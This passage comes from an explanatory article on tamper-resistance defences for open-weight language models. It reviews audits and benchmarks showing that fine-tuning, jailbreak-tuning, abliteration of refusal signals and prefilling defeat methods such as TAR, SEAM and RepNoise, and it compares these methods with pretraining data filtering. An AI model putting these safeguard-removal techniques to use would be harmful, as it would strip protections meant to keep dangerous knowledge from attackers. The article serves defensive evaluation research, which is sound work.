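| Adjusting how the step size changes during the attack (TAR) | Not tested | An attack that had sometimes failed now succeeded consistently |
| Putting the questions in the model's normal chat format and reading the whole answer (TAR, first release) | About 25%, with no attack | Above 45%, with no attack |

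RepNoise's original test program explains the second row. It did not shuffle the data and had no other source of randomness, so every repetition gave the same result. The auditors could reproduce the published numbers, but those numbers reflected only one of many possible runs.

The change of question format showed, without any fine-tuning, that the first TAR model still had knowledge the test had failed to detect. TAR's designers then independently released a second model, explaining that biology texts had contaminated the data meant to preserve harmless abilities. The new model no longer failed this way, but it often gave garbled answers to innocent questions such as "What is microbiology?"

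The auditors also fine-tuned the second model on TAR's own harmless data, the material it was meant to retain. Its accuracy on the biosecurity questions largely recovered. The model could hardly have learned about bioweapons from harmless text, so it must have still had most of that knowledge. With RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of the harmful behaviour, so both methods had made knowledge harder to access without deleting it.

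TAR's side effects were also worse than its designers' general knowledge test had suggested. These are the auditors' results for the second release:

| Test | Ordinary model | TAR model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Reasoning (BBH) | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 32.2% |
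| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

Few people would download a model that fails at school mathematics. The last two rows show that a developer who used TAR to suppress knowledge about weapons would also have weakened the model's refusals on other subjects.

The audit's attacks on TAR lasted 1,000 steps. The September 2024 claim covered attacks of that length, but the ICLR version's claim covers only those up to 500 steps, so the audit does not strictly refute the narrower claim. The four strong attacks in the ICLR version's own results are better evidence against it.

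### Why a defence has to face attackers who adapt

Anyone attacking a safeguard on published weights can try as often as they like and keep the best result. If an attack succeeds in 30% of runs, a test that runs it once will probably report that the defence held. But at least one of five runs will succeed about 83% of the time, and a failed run takes only some computing time. An average over many attacks is also misleading, because an attacker needs only one that works. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of TAR's original 28 attacks used the same basic approach and the same dataset with different settings. Two attacks that trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights both defeated TAR, as its designers had reported, but they counted for only one fourteenth of the average.

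Attackers can also study a defence and design attacks for its particular mechanism. Testing a defence with such attacks is called adaptive evaluation. The auditors plotted failed attacks on TAR and found that the first few steps changed the weights enormously, which probably damaged the model before it could learn anything. They then designed an attack that avoided this early instability, and it worked reliably. TAR's high entropy after an attack seems to have come partly from the early damage.

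The TAR team showed that it could patch particular weaknesses by adding new attacks to those simulated in training. But attackers choose their attack after release, when the developer can no longer patch the released weights. Attackers have been breaking published defences against adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a classifier) in this way for a decade.

Qi and colleagues compare defences with safes, without concluding that a defence must withstand everything. A testing laboratory can certify that a safe resists an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar claim about a model would include the permitted types of attack, the budget, and both the worst and average results.

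### Longer attacks on newer defences

By 2026 TAR had many successors. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen such methods into two groups. Anchoring methods, including TAR, try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Self-destruction methods let it learn but try to make its general abilities collapse in the process, so that the resulting harmful model is useless to the attacker.

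They built six of these defences, not including TAR, into four open models of 7 to 8 billion weights, and attacked every combination of defence and model. They used the same attack throughout, varying only its step size (three values) and its length (up to 3,375 steps), so that an unusually clever attack could not explain a failure. An automatic judge scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully helpful).

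In all 72 runs, the protected model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372. With the largest step size, six protected versions of Llama 3.1 ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected version ended at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the same part of training as it did without a defence.

The one partial exception was a method called VAA, which kept the Zephyr model at or below 0.069 throughout. However, that version of Zephyr was much less capable from the start, scoring 0.425 on general tests against 0.664 for the ordinary one. In some other runs, the attack succeeded only by making the model less capable, which is what a self-destruction method is supposed to achieve. Each run used a single random seed, and the audit of TAR suggests that repeated runs would have favoured the attacker.

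Zloczower and colleagues trace the failures to a feature the designs share. Every method relies on resistance to small weight changes, resistance to a short simulated attack, or a trained link between harmful and harmless behaviour. Nothing maintains that protection after release, and further training eventually moves the weights out of the region where it holds. A developer could train against longer simulated attacks, but the attacker can see the result and train for longer still.

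### TamperBench's comparison of 21 models

Different teams had tested their defences with different attacks and scores, so nobody could say which worked best. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of the field which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while independent testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

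TamperBench is a public set of tools for making such comparisons. Its main experiment covered 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had protected, one of them with TAR. Most of the nine kinds of tampering it used were forms of fine-tuning, on either harmful or harmless data, and one altered the numbers inside the model while it ran. For each pairing of model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. A result counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test, which excludes models that comply with every request but can no longer give useful answers.

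For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on the same scale from 0 to 1. Jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with tricks from jailbreak prompts, was the most effective type. It scored highest on 14 models and averaged 0.84, only slightly above the 0.82 for plain fine-tuning on harmful examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more harmful, so a company that adapts a model for its business may weaken the safeguards without intending to. Smaller tests on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so size alone offers no protection.

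TAR reduced the worst result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12. But the TAR model scored about 18% on the general knowledge test before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Part of that loss arose because the TAR model did not answer in the requested format. Hossain and colleagues themselves also applied seven defences, including TAR, to three models. TAR lowered the average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

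The defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, limited to 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. With its settings tuned for this attack, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. That is useful against accidents and careless customers. Under a full-strength attack, however, harmfulness reached at least 0.82 with every tuned defence.

*TamperTest*, another set of testing tools, measures safety and ability throughout fine-tuning, because a single score at the end of an attack can hide how long a defence lasted. It combines the measurements into one number for comparing models. This approach suits the realistic aim of such defences, which is to make attacks take more effort.

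### Tampering without any training

All the defences so far assume that an attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried two well-known methods that involve no training. Abliteration edits the weights to remove an internal signal associated with refusing. Prefilling supplies the opening words of a compliant answer, which the model then continues. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can use either method at little cost.

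The team trained models with TAR and with SEAM, a self-destruction method. Across several models and three sets of harmful requests, the two methods raised the success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. These are the results of abliteration on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Set of requests | Ordinary model | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
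| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection here because the collapse it builds into the model is triggered only by fine-tuning. Prefilling alone had a much smaller effect on these models, usually adding less than ten percentage points.

TAR appears to hold up better, though the evidence is shaky. The paper reports both 33% and 77% for TAR on HarmBench, from what it describes as the same search. The TAR models also came from a shortened version of the training, which simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps where the original used 64. In the abliteration results, a request counts as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the edit produced a harmful answer. A real attacker would want fewer variants, but ten well-chosen ones achieved about 85% of the full effect on average.

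Kuo and colleagues propose a partial defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which developers can add to TAR or SEAM. ART applies abliteration during training so that the model learns to keep refusing after its refusal signal has been removed. It reduced the success rates of abliteration, prefilling and the two combined by 10% to 20%. Even if those are percentage points, a 73% success rate would stay above 50%. Like TAR, ART trains the model against a known attack, so developers still have to deal with new attacks as they appear.

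A second study, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, reached a similar result with three other models, including one whose developers had built safety into its pretraining and one with a self-destruction safeguard. Combining hostile instructions with prefilling produced substantially more harmful answers, as did removing refusal signals. The study recommends testing every open model at the level of its prompts, internal signals and weights before release.

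### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

If the knowledge is in the weights, someone will probably find a way to extract it. Developers can instead remove the relevant texts before pretraining, so that the model never learns the subject. An attacker then has to teach it to the model, which requires suitable training material as well as computing time. Removing the model's refusals through abliteration doesn't help, because the model lacks the knowledge.

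*Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data for language models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtering had several stages and used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The resulting models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text, far more than most attacks on TAR involved. However, a filter will miss some texts, and a model can piece together part of a subject from related subjects. Filtering also cannot stop a user from giving the model a document on the missing subject and asking for help with it.

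The latest result adds active suppression to the filter. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, published in November, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical fifth of a large collection of web texts and pretrained models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed texts, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how much medical text an attacker needed for fine-tuning before the model predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. For models with about 1 billion weights, the results were:

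| Method | Tokens of medical text needed | Compared with filtering documents |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 1× |
| RMU, applied after filtering and pretraining | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Filtering single words and passages | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| Filtering documents plus suppression (DETER) | 2.09 million | 20.4× |

The advantage grew with model size, from threefold for the smallest model (113 million weights) to 20-fold for the largest. General ability hardly declined. Performance in biology, the subject closest to medicine, fell somewhat more than it did with filtering alone.

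All these numbers are small. The 2.09 million tokens are about as much text as fifteen or twenty novels and equal 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, so the attacker still needs far less data than training from scratch would take. On medical test questions, DETER's lead over filtering single passages had also disappeared by the end of the longest attacks. Glarou and Jaggi say their results may not carry over to larger models or to hazardous subjects.

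These budgets are much smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two tests measure different things. DETER's attacker succeeds as soon as the model predicts medical prose as well as an unfiltered model does, which may require little more than learning the vocabulary and style. *Deep Ignorance* tested its models with questions about a much narrower field. The difficulty of an attack also depends on how much relevant text is available. Medical articles are free to download in enormous numbers, while someone trying to restore knowledge of a rare weapon might struggle to collect two million useful tokens.

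Filtering also works poorly for abilities that depend on general skill. A developer can leave out texts on enhancing a biological virus, but a model that is good at finding and fixing software bugs will be good at finding bugs to exploit, whatever texts the developer removes.

### A refusal without a service around it

TAR, ART and filtering all affect what a model is inclined or able to do. Even if one of them worked perfectly, it would not restore the developer's ability to log use, ban users or shut the model down.

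The developer also could not repair the safeguard on copies that people already have. It can release a better version, but an attacker will choose the old one.

A safeguard in the weights also applies equally to everyone who holds them, unlike the filters that distinguish Claude Fable from Claude Mythos. If a model was trained without text about dangerous viruses, a vaccine laboratory would have to fine-tune that knowledge back in, just as a terrorist would.
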